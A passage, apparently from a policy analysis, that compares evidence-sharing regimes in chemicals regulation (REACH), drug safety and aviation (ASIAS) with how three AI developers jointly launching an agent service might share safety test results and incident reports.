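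| Aviation (ASIAS) | No | Flight recorders measure similar things, but definitions of a close encounter vary | During normal operation |
| A joint AI launch | Generally not between partners | Developers mostly write their own tests and thresholds | Partners need them before launch |

REACH is a better analogy for the assembled agent service than for separate AI models. Chemical companies can share a study because they all sell the substance it describes. A test of A's model is little evidence of whether B's model is safe, so rivals could not replace their own tests with each other's. But A, B and C will sell one service, and each has tested it, so their results describe the same product, at least until one of them updates its part. A chemical's basic properties do not change in this way, so its registrants can rely on a study for much longer.

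Chemical and drug companies also have different reasons to share. If a chemical company refuses, ECHA can let a newcomer use its data anyway. Drug companies share partly because the authorisation holder is responsible for safety information that its partner may receive first. A, B and C have no equivalent of ECHA to settle a dispute, though each can refuse to launch. Legislators could create an incentive like the one drug companies have by making every developer in a joint service responsible for reporting the service's serious incidents. This would do more to encourage sharing of evidence that emerges after launch than of test results before it.

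Aviation is the furthest from a joint launch in timing, because airlines can look for patterns that come before accidents in data from a very large number of flights, most of them safe. A new AI service has no such record. Removing names would also help less in a joint launch. ASIAS looks for problems that affect many airlines, such as a badly designed approach to a runway, so it rarely matters whose plane was involved. In a partnership of three, A and B could easily guess that a finding about safeguards concerned C, and C would need to know this to fix the problem. An anonymous exchange would be more useful for sharing near misses among many developers after launch, when a shared weakness matters more than whose model showed it first.
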